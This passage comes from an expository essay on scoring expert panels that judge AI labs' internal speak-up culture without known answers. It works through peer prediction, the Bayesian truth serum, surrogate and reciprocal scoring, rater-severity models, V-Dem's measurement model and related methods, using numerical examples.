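ln P(reference rater's report | her own report).

After a "bad" report, the probabilities are 54% for "good" and 46% for "bad". After a "good" report, they are 71% and 29%. A rater with a bad impression who reports it can expect a score of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46, or −0.69. If she says "good" instead, she can expect 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29, or −0.75. The honest report has a slightly higher expected score, and the organiser can enlarge the difference by multiplying all the scores. A large enough multiple also makes it worth a rater's time to study the lab properly.

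This argument holds only if raters agree with the organiser about the probabilities, their impressions are independent given the lab's true culture, and the reference rater is honest. If everyone always says "good", each rater scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest raters average about −0.63. A panel could therefore score higher by ignoring the labs.

Miller and colleagues offer a proof but don't test their method against known answers. They cite a 1989 experiment in which people learned, through training and feedback, that honesty was to their advantage under this kind of scoring rule. Experts on a culture panel would probably need similar practice, or would have to trust the organiser that honesty is to their advantage.

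### The Bayesian truth serum

Nobody knows how often raters get a good impression of a lab with a poor culture, so an organiser could only guess the probabilities that peer prediction requires. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, replaces them with a second question. Each rater gives her own answer and then predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. Her information score is

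ln(actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share for that answer),

where the average is a geometric mean. She also gets a prediction score, which is the sum, over all the possible answers, of

actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share).

The organiser multiplies the prediction score by a positive constant and adds it to the information score.

Suppose 40% of raters call a lab's speak-up culture weak and the panel's average prediction of that share was 25%. Everyone who answered "weak" gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. If the average prediction for "not weak" was 75%, everyone who answered "not weak" gets ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. A rater who predicted exactly 40% gets a prediction score of zero, the maximum. Predicting 25% gives about −0.05, and predicting 10% gives about −0.31.

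Honest reports get higher expected scores because a rater's own impression is evidence about other people's. In the peer-prediction example, a rater with a bad impression expects 46% of the others to share it, while a rater with a good impression expects only 29% of the others to have a bad one. A rater with a bad impression therefore has reason to think the panel will underestimate how common bad impressions are. With a very large panel, her expected information score is 0.15 if she reports "bad" and −0.19 if she reports "good".

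According to *Collective Revelation*, such results assume that personal beliefs come from independent random events and that everyone knows how those events are distributed. Prelec's original proof also assumes a very large group. On a panel of 12, the 40% in the example would be about five raters, and if two of them changed their minds, the score for "weak" would fall from 0.51 to zero.

Raters earn the 0.47 for giving an answer that is more common than the panel expected, whether or not it is true and however they arrived at it. A rater who answered "weak" after interviewing thirty employees gets the same information score as one who chose it by tossing a coin. Raters would also earn 0.47 if 40% of the panel answered "weak" because they had heard the same false rumour in confidence, or because they applied a severe marking standard that the rest of the panel hadn't expected.

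The result may still be a clue about the lab. Suppose the 40% who answered "weak" are former employees. They know that outsiders admire the lab, so they expect 45% of the panel to say "weak". The outsiders don't know what the employees saw, and expect 17%. The geometric mean of the panel's predictions is about 25%. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that is more common than the panel predicted, so it would pick "weak" even though 60% of the panel disagrees. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that ordinary confidence ratings don't measure what matters, which is how sure people are "that they have unique information".

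Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested this rule in 2017 on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. *Surprising Popularity*, a blog post on the study, points out that the rule can be applied to almost any topic, even the morality of abortion, because nobody has to learn the truth later. This also calls for caution, since the rule picks an answer even when there is no correct one.

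Tests of the truth serum itself have looked at honesty. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. However, people know whether they recognise a name, whereas an honest rater can still be wrong about a lab.

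### Correcting for the other raters' mistakes

Surrogate scoring rules are meant to estimate the score an expert would have received if the truth were known. They work for yes/no questions, such as "Did lab X delay a release in 2026 because an employee objected?" Each expert gives a probability *q* that the answer is yes. To score an expert, the analyst picks another at random and draws a yes or no using that person's stated probability. This draw serves as the reference answer.

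Let *e*₁ be the chance that the reference answer is no when the truth is yes, and *e*₀ the chance that it is yes when the truth is no. Let *S* be an ordinary scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as 1 minus the squared error. If the reference answer is yes, the expert's score is

[(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*q*, yes) − *e*₁ *S*(*q*, no)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

If it is no, her score is

[(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*q*, no) − *e*₀ *S*(*q*, yes)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

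Suppose *e*₁ is 20%, *e*₀ is 10% and an expert says 80%. If the truth were known, she would score 0.96 for a yes and 0.36 for a no. The formulas give her 1.13 when the reference answer is yes and 0.27 when it is no. If the truth is yes, she has an 80% chance of scoring 1.13 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.27, which averages 0.96. If the truth is no, her average is 0.36. Over many questions, the reference answer's mistakes therefore cancel out.

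The analyst can work out the error rates from how often raters agree. Suppose that, over many questions, one randomly drawn reference answer is yes 38% of the time, two are both yes 26.2% of the time, and three are all yes 20.5% of the time. If the analyst also knows that the true answer is usually no, only one solution fits these numbers. The true answer is yes for 40% of the questions, *e*₁ is 20% and *e*₀ is 10%.

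Experts score better by answering honestly only if the questions are similar and independent, each expert approaches them all in the same way, and the experts' errors are independent of one another. A culture panel would struggle to find independent questions because the answers for any one lab are related. It would also have few questions from which to estimate the experts' error rates.

Under two of the three scoring rules that Liu and colleagues tried, surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true accuracy in nine of the 14 test sets. Under the same two rules, three other peer-prediction methods reached that level in at most two sets, although their designers had different aims. The majority view was a reasonable guide in all 14 sets. It was correct on about 86% to 96% of the questions in the seven sets of forecasts, and on 58% to 76% in the seven sets of quiz answers and similar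 judgments. Nobody knows how often the majority view would be correct among experts on lab culture.

Stinson and colleagues had similar success with a statistical model that estimated each person's accuracy and overconfidence along with the truth of the claims. The model was given no true answers, yet it was about as accurate as a method that used the true answers to 600 claims to correct each person's probabilities. With that method, the group judged 82% of the remaining claims correctly.

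### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring makes the use of other people's judgment explicit. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median answer. A typical score is minus the squared distance between her forecast *f* and that median *m*:

score = −(*f* − *m*)².

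This resembles scoring by closeness to the group, but the forecaster knows that the people she must match are unusually good and are trying to find the truth. If she has no reason to think she knows more than they do, her best prediction of their answer is her own best estimate.

The forecasters must also expect one another to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who share a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win if all three write zero without thinking, if all write 100 million after a quick search, or if all write 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the modelling, and expects serious work to lead everyone to the same figure, they can win only if all three do the modelling.

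In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including oil prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for forecasting close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. By the main measure, based on people's medians, the second group was about as accurate as the first, and both did better than the third. By a measure that used all five percentiles, the second group was slightly less accurate than the first. The study shows that people will work to match a panel they have reason to trust, but it can't show that a panel on lab culture deserves that trust.

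The second study is closer to a culture panel's problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American Covid deaths various policies would prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the country didn't adopt. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of 13 policies and policy combinations had a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ones for contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to the high ranking for stay-at-home orders.

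The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which did resolve. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had already recorded almost 317,000 deaths by late September. The teams had drawn on published models, clinical papers and news stories, so they could agree closely on the policies and still be wrong in the same direction about how the epidemic would develop.

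### When every rater reads the same documents

Suppose 20 raters judge several labs from the same public documents. Lab A publishes the most, including a whistleblower policy, detailed safety reports and encouraging remarks from staff. All 20 raters judge its speak-up culture to be sound and estimate that about 80% of its staff could safely get a release delayed. The true figure is 40% because managers quietly pass over people who object. No public document mentions this.

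Every method in this section rewards the mistake. All the raters are close to the group. In peer prediction, each rater matches her reference rater and scores −0.34, the highest score in the example. If the panel predicted on average that 90% would say "sound", everyone gets an information score of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, under the truth serum. Under reciprocal scoring, two panels of ten correctly predict each other's figure of 80% and win their prizes.

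The surrogate formulas give the wrong error rates when raters all make the same mistakes. If the raters give identical answers across a set of questions and say yes to 38% of them, then a single reference answer is yes 38% of the time, and two or three reference answers are all yes equally often. The only solution is that both error rates are zero, so the analyst would conclude that the raters never make mistakes.

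The table shows how a former employee who knows what happens to people who object would score if she replaced one of the 20 experts and answered honestly.

| Method | Rater who follows the documents | Former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the group (answers of 80% and 40%) | 0 | −1,600 |
| Peer prediction, with a reference rater who says "good" | −0.34 | −0.62 |
| Truth serum, if the panel predicted that 2% would say "weak" | −0.03 | 0.92 |
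| Truth serum, if the panel predicted that 10% would say "weak" | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Surrogate scoring (90% and 10% chances that the culture is sound) | About 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Reciprocal scoring, with another panel's median at 80% | 0 | −1,600 |

Only the Bayesian truth serum can favour a former employee who dissents from the rest of the panel, and whether it does depends on how much dissent the other experts expected. If they know that a former employee has joined the panel, they may well expect more, which would lower her score.

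These methods assume that raters make separate errors, so that two raters' reports are related only through the lab's actual culture. Here the reports are also related through the documents, so the scores measure how well each rater predicts what a reader of those documents will say. In the model behind reciprocal scoring, effort moves a forecaster's estimate closer to the truth, but at lab A, more time with the documents only moves it closer to 80%.

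Liu and colleagues point out that no mechanism can guarantee honest answers without access to the truth if raters have "side information" with which they can coordinate their reports. Raters can coordinate by accident if they read the same documents. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index are in a similar position, because they all grade from evidence that the institute has gathered.

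### Partial remedies

Peer prediction lets organisers choose the reference rater, so they could pair a former employee of lab A with an auditor who has interviewed staff there, or with someone who left a different team in another year. If two such people separately describe the same treatment of objectors, the documents are unlikely to be why they agree. But former colleagues also share other sources, such as a group chat or one friend's account of being dismissed, so the organisers should ask where each story came from.

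Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to deal with private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. For a culture panel with 12 people on the other team, that chance would be 28%. If only insiders know the fact and each person has a 1% chance of learning it, the chance rises to 89%. The former employee would therefore be right to expect that the other team doesn't know, and the score would give her a reason to keep quiet.

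A second remedy is to ask about evidence that only the rater has. The question "Have you personally seen a manager at lab A delay a release because someone objected?" has a true answer for each person. The truth serum suits such questions because it was designed for private matters, although it still needs many respondents. An organiser could also borrow the idea of invented items by listing ten internal review procedures, three of them made up, and asking which ones an expert has heard of. An expert who claims to know an invented procedure is wrong, whatever the rest of the panel says. This would expose some bluffing, but it can't show whether what an honest witness saw was typical.

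The strongest remedy is to include some questions that resolve. Suppose an auditor will check one in ten of the former employee's answers against a confidential staff survey, while the organisers score the other nine against the panel. She believes the survey will show 40% and the panel will say 80%. With squared-error penalties, she minimises her expected penalty by answering 76% (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 80). If the organisers instead pay a flat fee for the nine unchecked answers, her best answer is 40%. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown made a more general version of this argument in a 2016 paper subtitled "Peer-prediction makes things worse".

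Organisers can also use resolved questions to test peer-based scores before relying on them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict objective outcomes. A culture panel could calculate reciprocal scores on its calibration questions and check whether the experts with the best scores were also the most accurate. Some of those questions should cover cases where public documents are likely to mislead, such as the results of a confidential survey at a lab that publishes a lot. Otherwise the scores could pass without being tested on the error the experts share.

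A few questions with known answers also help show how much to trust a panel's agreement. When Stinson and colleagues combined people's probabilities as if each rested on separate evidence, the results were far too confident, even though the participants had answered individually. They conclude that a group needs some claims with known answers to make its combined probabilities match actual frequencies.

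### Coherence checks

An analyst can also check whether an expert's probabilities are coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability. This requires neither a true answer nor a second rater. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that someone at lab X will formally object to its next release. She gives a 60% chance of a delay if someone objects and 10% if nobody does. Together these imply a 35% chance of a delay. If she separately puts that chance at 15%, at least one of her answers must be wrong.

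The size of the inconsistency can serve as a score. Suppose an expert gives probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% to a weak, an adequate and a strong culture, which add up to 120%. The nearest coherent probabilities, measured by squared distance, are about 43%, 33% and 23%, each 6.7 points lower. Her incoherence score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, or about 11.5 points. A score of zero would mean her probabilities were coherent.

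Respondents sometimes make simple errors. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of the 1,479 people who completed the survey in their first study because their percentiles did not rise in order on at least two questions. The respondents were members of the public, so experts may do better.

Some evidence suggests that more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. In work published in 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked forecasters extra, logically related questions, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. In two studies, this improved the combined forecasts by up to 30% compared with a simple average. Because that figure includes the benefit of the adjustments, it doesn't show how much more accurate the coherent forecasters were. The questions also had known answers, so the result may not apply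 to judgments about lab culture.

The raters who trusted lab A's documents could all pass a coherence check, because consistent answers can still be wrong. An expert who knows about the check can also use a calculator to make her numbers add up. A culture panel therefore has more to gain from using the check during the interview than from using it to weight the experts. An expert who is shown that her answers imply both 35% and 15% may realise that she pictured a formal objection in one question and a casual complaint in the other.

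## Estimating how severe and how consistent each rater is

An expert whose probabilities are coherent may still mark labs more harshly than her colleagues. An analyst can estimate this difference in severity from the ratings alone, as long as the raters rated some of the same labs. The analyst can also estimate how consistent each rater is, meaning how much the rater's marks vary for no apparent reason.

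### Severity and the plain average

The basic model treats each mark as a sum:

rating = lab's standing + rater's severity + noise.

Severity is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a generous one. Noise covers everything else, such as a document the rater overlooked.

Suppose three raters score labs out of 100 for how managers respond to objections, and each rater has time for only two labs.

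| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 55 | 50 | – |
| Rater 2 | 70 | – | 60 |
| Rater 3 | – | 80 | 75 |
| Plain average | 62.5 | 65 | 67.5 |
| Standing estimated by the model | 70 | 65 | 60 |

The plain average ranks lab C first and lab A last. But both raters who scored lab A rated it above the other lab they scored, and rater 3 rated B above C. Lab A comes last only because the harshest rater scored it and the most generous one didn't.

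The model compares raters on the labs they share. Rater 2 gave lab A 15 points more than rater 1 did, and rater 3 gave lab C 15 points more than rater 2 did. Rater 3 should therefore be 30 points more generous than rater 1, and their marks for lab B differ by exactly that much. If the three severities average zero, they are −15, 0 and 15, with higher numbers meaning more generous raters. Subtracting each rater's severity from their marks gives labs A, B and C standings of 70, 65 and 60, which reverses their original order.

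The analyst has to assume that the raters' severities average zero, or make a similar assumption, because adding 10 points to every lab and making every rater 10 points more severe would fit the marks equally well. Comparing raters therefore can't reveal that the whole panel is too lenient.

Real marks don't fit exactly, so the analyst chooses the standings and severities that minimize the sum of squared errors. With six marks and five unknowns, a single stray mark has a large effect. If rater 3 had given lab C 81 instead of 75, the estimated standings would be 71, 64 and 63, and B's lead over C would shrink from five points to one.

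Severity can also make a panel look more divided than it is. *When Experts Disagree* (René Lindstädt, Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin, 2018) gives the example of three raters who place three political parties on a scale from 0 to 10. The first gives them 10, 8 and 6, the second 8, 6 and 4, and the third 4, 2 and 0. A common index of agreement compares the spread of the marks with the spread that random marks would have. It is only about 0.07 for each party, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the raters agree completely about the order of the parties and the gaps between them, so the severity model would fit their marks exactly.

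### Calibration with confidence

The statistician R. A. Fisher worked out the basic model in 1940 for trials of crop treatments. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) adapted it for panels that assess research or grant proposals. Each assessor gives a score and an uncertainty, and she should think there is a two-thirds chance that the right score lies within that distance of hers. The method divides each squared error by the square of the uncertainty, so a score with an uncertainty of 5 points counts four times as much as one with an uncertainty of 10.

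The method works only if shared cases connect all the assessors, either directly or through other assessors. If academics score five labs, former employees score four different ones, and nobody scores labs from both sets, there is no way to tell from the marks which group is harsher.

MacKay and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true values. Fifteen assessors gave 3,000 items scores out of 100, and their severities typically differed from the average by 15 points. With two assessors per item, the plain average had a mean error of about 10 points, and reducing that to 6 points took more than six assessors per item. Fisher's method reached 6 points with two or three, and using the assessors' stated uncertainties reduced the error by about one more point.

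The results for a real competition were less clear. Eleven assessors at a university had scored 43 funding proposals, two to each proposal, and the top ten received grants. The estimated severities ranged from 25 points below the average assessor to 18 points above. One assessor's marks averaged 61, about six points below the panel's average, but this assessor had weak proposals to score, and the method estimated that the marks were about 13 points too generous. Some panels adjust for severity by shifting each assessor's marks to the same average, which would have raised this assessor's marks even further.

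The choice of method substantially changed which proposals were in the top ten. But a statistical comparison of the models slightly favoured the plain average, and the differences were too small for a firm conclusion. Even after the adjustment, each proposal's true score had about a one in three chance of being more than 8 points from its estimate, so only the top three were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues conclude that such panels need to plan better who assesses what, since no calculation can make up for too few shared cases.

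They also warn that the method gives extra weight to assessors who claim more confidence. That is a serious weakness for a panel on lab culture, because most experts give ranges that are too narrow. The panel should probably ignore stated confidence when it estimates severity, unless calibration questions have shown that more confident experts are more accurate.

### How V-Dem compares thousands of raters

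The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg. It has recruited more than 5,000 experts to rate aspects of politics that nobody can observe directly, and aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country. For example, experts rate freedom from political killings from 0, where killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve them, to 4, where there are none. To choose a score between these extremes, they have to decide whether a government "somewhat" or "mostly" respects this freedom.

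Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how the project turns these ratings into estimates. The model belongs to item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. It assumes that each country has a true position *z* on a continuous scale, and that each expert perceives this position with some error. The expert then converts what she perceives into a rating by using her own thresholds. If τₖ is the highest position that she would still rate *k*, and σ is the typical size of her errors, then

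P(she gives rating *k*) = F((τₖ − *z*)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − *z*)/σ),

where F is usually the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a country's position is 0.4. One expert gives a 3 to any country she judges to be between 0 and 1, and her typical error is 0.5, so she has a 67% chance of rating this country 3. A harsher expert whose thresholds are all one unit higher has the same chance of rating it 2. An expert with the first one's thresholds but a typical error of 2 has only a 20% chance of rating it 3, and could easily give any other rating.

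Separate thresholds can capture more kinds of difference than a single severity can. Two experts may agree on what counts as systematic killing but disagree on how few deaths count as "isolated cases". The model also gives more weight to experts with smaller errors. It estimates the size of an expert's errors from how well their ratings correlate with those of others who rated the same cases, so an expert whose ratings are unrelated to anyone else's has almost no influence.

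Most experts know only one country, so V-Dem needs ways to link experts who rate different countries. About 12% of its experts have rated at least one extra country over a long period, and about 350 have rated several countries for a single date. The project also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented countries that any expert can rate. If one expert gives an invented country a 2 and another gives it a 3, the difference can't come from what they know about real countries. V-Dem's first batch, in 2015 and 2016, had 116 vignettes for 31 questions, and 599 experts from 94 countries took part. After each round, the project replaces vignettes that experts rank in inconsistent orders.

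Even this doesn't provide enough links, so the model starts from the average of each country's raw ratings, weighted by the experts' stated confidence, and adjusts it only where the links show that some experts are harsher than others. If a country's experts have rated few of the same cases as other experts, its score still reflects how harsh they are.

Pemstein and colleagues tried other starting assumptions and got odd results. When they assumed that every country was probably near the middle of the scale, the estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013 and 2014, the only years for which all the raters agreed that the country had no political killings. When they assumed that each year would resemble the one before, Germany's good record after the war raised its scores for the years of the Holocaust. Smoothing scores across years in this way could also hide an abrupt change in a lab's culture,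 so a panel that rates labs every year should be careful about using it.

V-Dem also avoids counting the same judgment many times. If no expert changes a country's rating for 30 years, the model treats those years as one observation. Four identical quarterly ratings of a lab would likewise be closer to one judgment than to four.

### How much the adjustment changes

*IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) compared six versions of the model with plain averages, using 1,048 experts' ratings of political killings. The six versions' estimates correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.99, and also correlated highly with the averages. So most countries kept roughly the same relative position after the adjustments.

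The adjustments affected the uncertainty more. For Russia and Turkey, the 95% ranges around the plain averages covered the whole scale in many years, so readers could barely use the averages to tell one period from another. One expert on Russia had rated the Stalin era as freer from political killings than other periods. The versions of the model that estimate each expert's reliability gave this expert less influence and produced much narrower ranges.

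The high correlations could mean that V-Dem's experts use the scale in similar ways, but Marquardt and Pemstein point out that the experts may instead share too few cases for the model to detect their differences. To find out which methods recover the true values, they simulated ratings from experts with known severity and reliability. Most versions of the model did about as well as the plain average when the experts differed little, but versions that allowed for differences in reliability were clearly more accurate when those differences were large. The adjustment is therefore fairly safe, but its benefits depend on how different the raters are, which the organisers of a lab panel won't know in advance.

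### Do raters' standards drift?

V-Dem's model compares raters with one another, so it can't detect a change that affects them all at once. This limitation was the subject of a 2024 dispute over whether democracy is declining worldwide. That dispute is the closest thing to a test of expert ratings of a trait that has no true value.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, accept that V-Dem's average scores have fallen modestly over the past decade but found little sign of decline in measures that don't require judgment. Ruling parties lose elections about as often as before, and leaders evade term limits no more often. The evidence on press freedom was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists but fewer were murdered.

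Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic or adopted stricter standards as the news covered democratic decline more heavily. If the same coverage affects every expert, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in their shared bias. V-Dem's model allows some experts to be harsher than others, but it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time.

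They also consider the explanation that leaders have switched to subtler methods that experts notice but election results don't reveal. They think such methods, if successful, should still help ruling parties win more elections. But most of their measures concern elections, so they might not detect a government that kept elections competitive while weakening the courts.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) replied for the project in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024, and 88% thought that democracy had declined around the world over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about the country they knew best.

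To test whether experts' opinions about democracy worldwide affect their opinions about their own country, the researchers asked a random half of the experts about the world first and the other half about their own country first. Being asked about the world first lowered experts' ratings of their own country's democratic trend by 4% of the scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%, so the effect could be zero. It also lowered their ratings of an unrelated trend, the quality of local restaurants, by 8% of the scale, with an interval of 2% to 14%.

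Marquardt and colleagues see this as a sign that experts can keep their pessimism about the world out of judgments on their own subject. A sceptic could answer that the mood in the experiment lowered people's opinion of restaurants, and that the interval for democracy is wide enough to include an effect of the same size. Changing the order of two questions is also a weak substitute for ten years of bad news, and it doesn't test whether experts have become stricter about what counts as a free election.

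The researchers also compared the experts' opinions with how they had changed their own country's scores on questions about liberal democracy since 2012. Experts' views of their country predicted these changes almost twice as strongly as their views of the world did. If the experts had been as optimistic about the world as they were pessimistic, the typical predicted change would have been 0.04 instead of −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1.

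Marquardt and colleagues consider this effect small, and it is small compared with the full scale. But it is about as large as the average change these experts recorded, which was only about −0.03. In the worst case for V-Dem, the link between pessimism and scores is entirely due to bias, and replacing these experts with neutral ones would remove nearly all of that decline. The causation may well run the other way, though, with experts becoming gloomier about the world after watching their own country decline.

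Gretchen Helmke, Eli Rau and their co-authors looked for the bias in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, they report finding no sign of it, though they say they couldn't test the idea directly. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* sides with Little and Meng. It notes that V-Dem's experts lowered Ukraine's score under a new government that held relatively free elections and arrested no opposition leaders, and says of the reason, "We can only guess." Maerz points out that V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores, and proposes having language models supply referenced background information for experts to check.

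The dispute is unsettled, but it matters for a panel on AI labs. If every rater became stricter after the Hugging Face break-in, all the labs would appear to get worse between 2026 and 2027, even if none had changed. The organisers could detect this by having raters score the same vignettes each year. If marks for an unchanged description fall by half a point, the raters' standards have probably risen by about that much. The vignettes wouldn't reveal a change in what raters believe about the facts, such as starting to assume the worst about anything a lab keeps secret. To detect that, the organisers would need the raters' reasons and some evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' judgment, such as staff surveys.

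Changes in the panel's membership can also look like changes in the labs. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns users not to compare scores from different releases, partly because some experts leave and others join. A lab panel should recalculate scores from the old and new ratings together instead of comparing this year's published score with last year's.

### Three other ways to infer competence

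Three older methods try to estimate how competent raters are without using true answers.

The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory in 1986. They wanted to find out what a community believes, such as which diseases are contagious, and which members know those beliefs best. The model assumes that each person knows the community's answer to a share *D* of the questions and guesses the rest. Two people should then agree on a share (1 + *D*₁*D*₂)/2 of yes/no questions. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of questions, and each agrees with rater 3 on 66%, the only solution is that raters 1 and 2 each know 80% of the answers and rater 3 knows 40%.

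The method first checks whether one set of shared answers can explain the group's agreement. If it can't, the group may contain two cultures, and a single competence score makes no sense. This check would help a lab panel by showing whether former employees and academics have different shared views. But the panel's consensus about how a lab treats objectors could be wrong, whereas an anthropologist studying what a community believes can treat its consensus as correct by definition.

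Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model in 1979 that estimates how often each rater gives each possible answer, depending on which answer is correct. They applied it to doctors who had assessed the same patients. The procedure starts with an initial estimate of the correct answer for each case, such as the majority's answer, and calculates every rater's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to revise the estimated answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

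The Dawid-Skene model can make good use of a biased rater. Suppose a harsh rater calls 90% of weak cultures weak but also 40% of sound ones. If half of all labs have sound cultures, a culture she calls weak has a 69% chance of being weak, while one she calls sound has an 86% chance of being sound, so her favorable verdicts are stronger evidence than her unfavorable ones.

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index can be calculated from one rater's marks alone. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau developed it from an idea of the statistician William Cochran. They argued that an expert should give different marks to different cases and similar marks to the same case on different occasions. The index divides the variation in a rater's marks between cases (discrimination) by the variation in their repeated marks for the same case (inconsistency).

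Suppose a rater scores three disguised case files twice, some weeks apart. She gives the first 28 and 32, the second 48 and 52, and the third 68 and 72. The variance of her three averages is 400 and the variance between her two marks for the same file is 8, so a simple version of the index is 50. A second rater gives the same files 38 and 52, 43 and 57, and 48 and 62. His averages have a variance of 25 and his repeated marks a variance of 98, so his index is about 0.26. His marks are of little use for judging the files, however much he knows.

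A high index proves much less than a low one. A rater who graded labs by the length of their safety documents would have an infinite index, because she would give each lab the same mark every time and give different labs different marks.

| Method | What counts as competence | What the analyst needs | Who could score well without knowing the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity model | Small errors after adjusting for severity | Raters who share some labs | Someone who reads the same news as the others |
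| V-Dem's model | Ratings that follow the estimated positions closely | Shared cases or vignettes, and many ratings | The same |
| Cultural consensus | Knowing the group's shared answers | Many questions that all raters answer | Someone who knows what the group believes |
| Dawid-Skene | Low error rates against the estimated truth | Many cases with several raters each | Someone who makes the same mistakes as the majority |
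| Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau | Telling cases apart consistently | Repeated marks from the same rater | Someone who consistently applies an irrelevant rule |

The first four methods infer competence from agreement, so they fail when raters share an error. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index doesn't compare raters with one another, so it avoids that problem but also can't show which rater is right. It is most useful for screening out people whose marks are mostly noise. The organisers could run this screening with disguised files or vignettes, since a rater would probably remember the mark she gave a famous lab.

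### A vignette about an invented lab

V-Dem writes its vignettes to fall near the boundary between two ratings, because that is where experts with different thresholds give different answers. On the earlier scale for staff objections, a 3 meant that managers had replied with reasons but changed no release, and a 4 meant that an objection had changed or moved at least one release. A vignette for the boundary between them might read:

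> Lab V has 900 employees. Over the past two years, four engineers objected in writing to planned releases on safety grounds. Managers met each engineer within a week and explained their decision in writing. All four releases went ahead on schedule with the planned features. After one objection, managers added a paragraph about the risk to the model's public documentation. All four engineers still work in the same teams. Nobody outside the product teams can order a delay.

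A rater who gives lab V a 4 rather than a 3 counts the new paragraph as a change to the release. The vignette doesn't include punishment or missing replies, so it can't show where a rater places the lower boundaries on the scale. A five-point scale has four boundaries, so eight vignettes would cover each one twice.

Vignettes work only if raters judge invented labs by the same standard as real ones. A rater might forgive a company she admires for something she would mark down in an invented one. The organisers should mix the vignettes with disguised cases and avoid details that bring a particular company to mind.

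### Seven raters and nine labs

The Future of Life Institute's latest index has seven raters and nine labs. If every rater on a panel that size scores every lab once on the same scale, there are 63 marks. The severity model has 15 unknowns (nine standings and six free severities), so the marks are more than enough to estimate them.

In this case, though, correcting for severity doesn't change the ranking. A harsh rater lowers every lab's average by the same amount, so the plain averages rank the labs in the same order as the model does. Severity still affects the published grades, because two harsh raters on a panel might turn every B into a C. The ranking can also depend on how widely each rater spreads their marks. Someone who gives marks from 1 to 5 has more influence on it than someone who gives only 2s and 3s, and neither the plain average nor the basic model corrects for that.

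If the noise in a mark is typically 0.6 points on a five-point scale, two labs' standings must differ by about 0.63 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Labs in the middle of the table will often be closer than that.

The panel might instead ask raters to score only the three labs they know best. It would then have 21 marks from which to estimate the same 15 unknowns, with two or three marks for most labs. Two labs would have to differ by at least 1.1 points to be told apart, and differences in rater severity could easily change the ranking. Having all seven raters score eight vignettes would add 56 marks and only eight unknowns, and would allow every rater to be compared with every other on the same cases. Vignettes are therefore most valuable when panel members know different labs.

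Estimating each rater's consistency is much harder. Even with all 63 marks, a rater's typical error could be anywhere from about two thirds of its estimated size to twice that size. One rater's errors would have to be more than twice as large as another's before the panel could be reasonably confident that the two differed in consistency. The panel can identify someone who marks almost at random, but it has no basis for giving the second most consistent rater less weight than the most consistent.

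V-Dem's full model would need even more data. It would have to estimate four thresholds for each of the seven raters, or 28 in all, and if no lab earns a 5, the ratings contain almost no information about where each rater's top threshold lies. A Dawid-Skene model with five categories would have to estimate 20 error rates per rater, or 140 in all, from 63 ratings. A panel of this size should use the basic model and treat all raters as equally consistent, unless one of them is plainly erratic.

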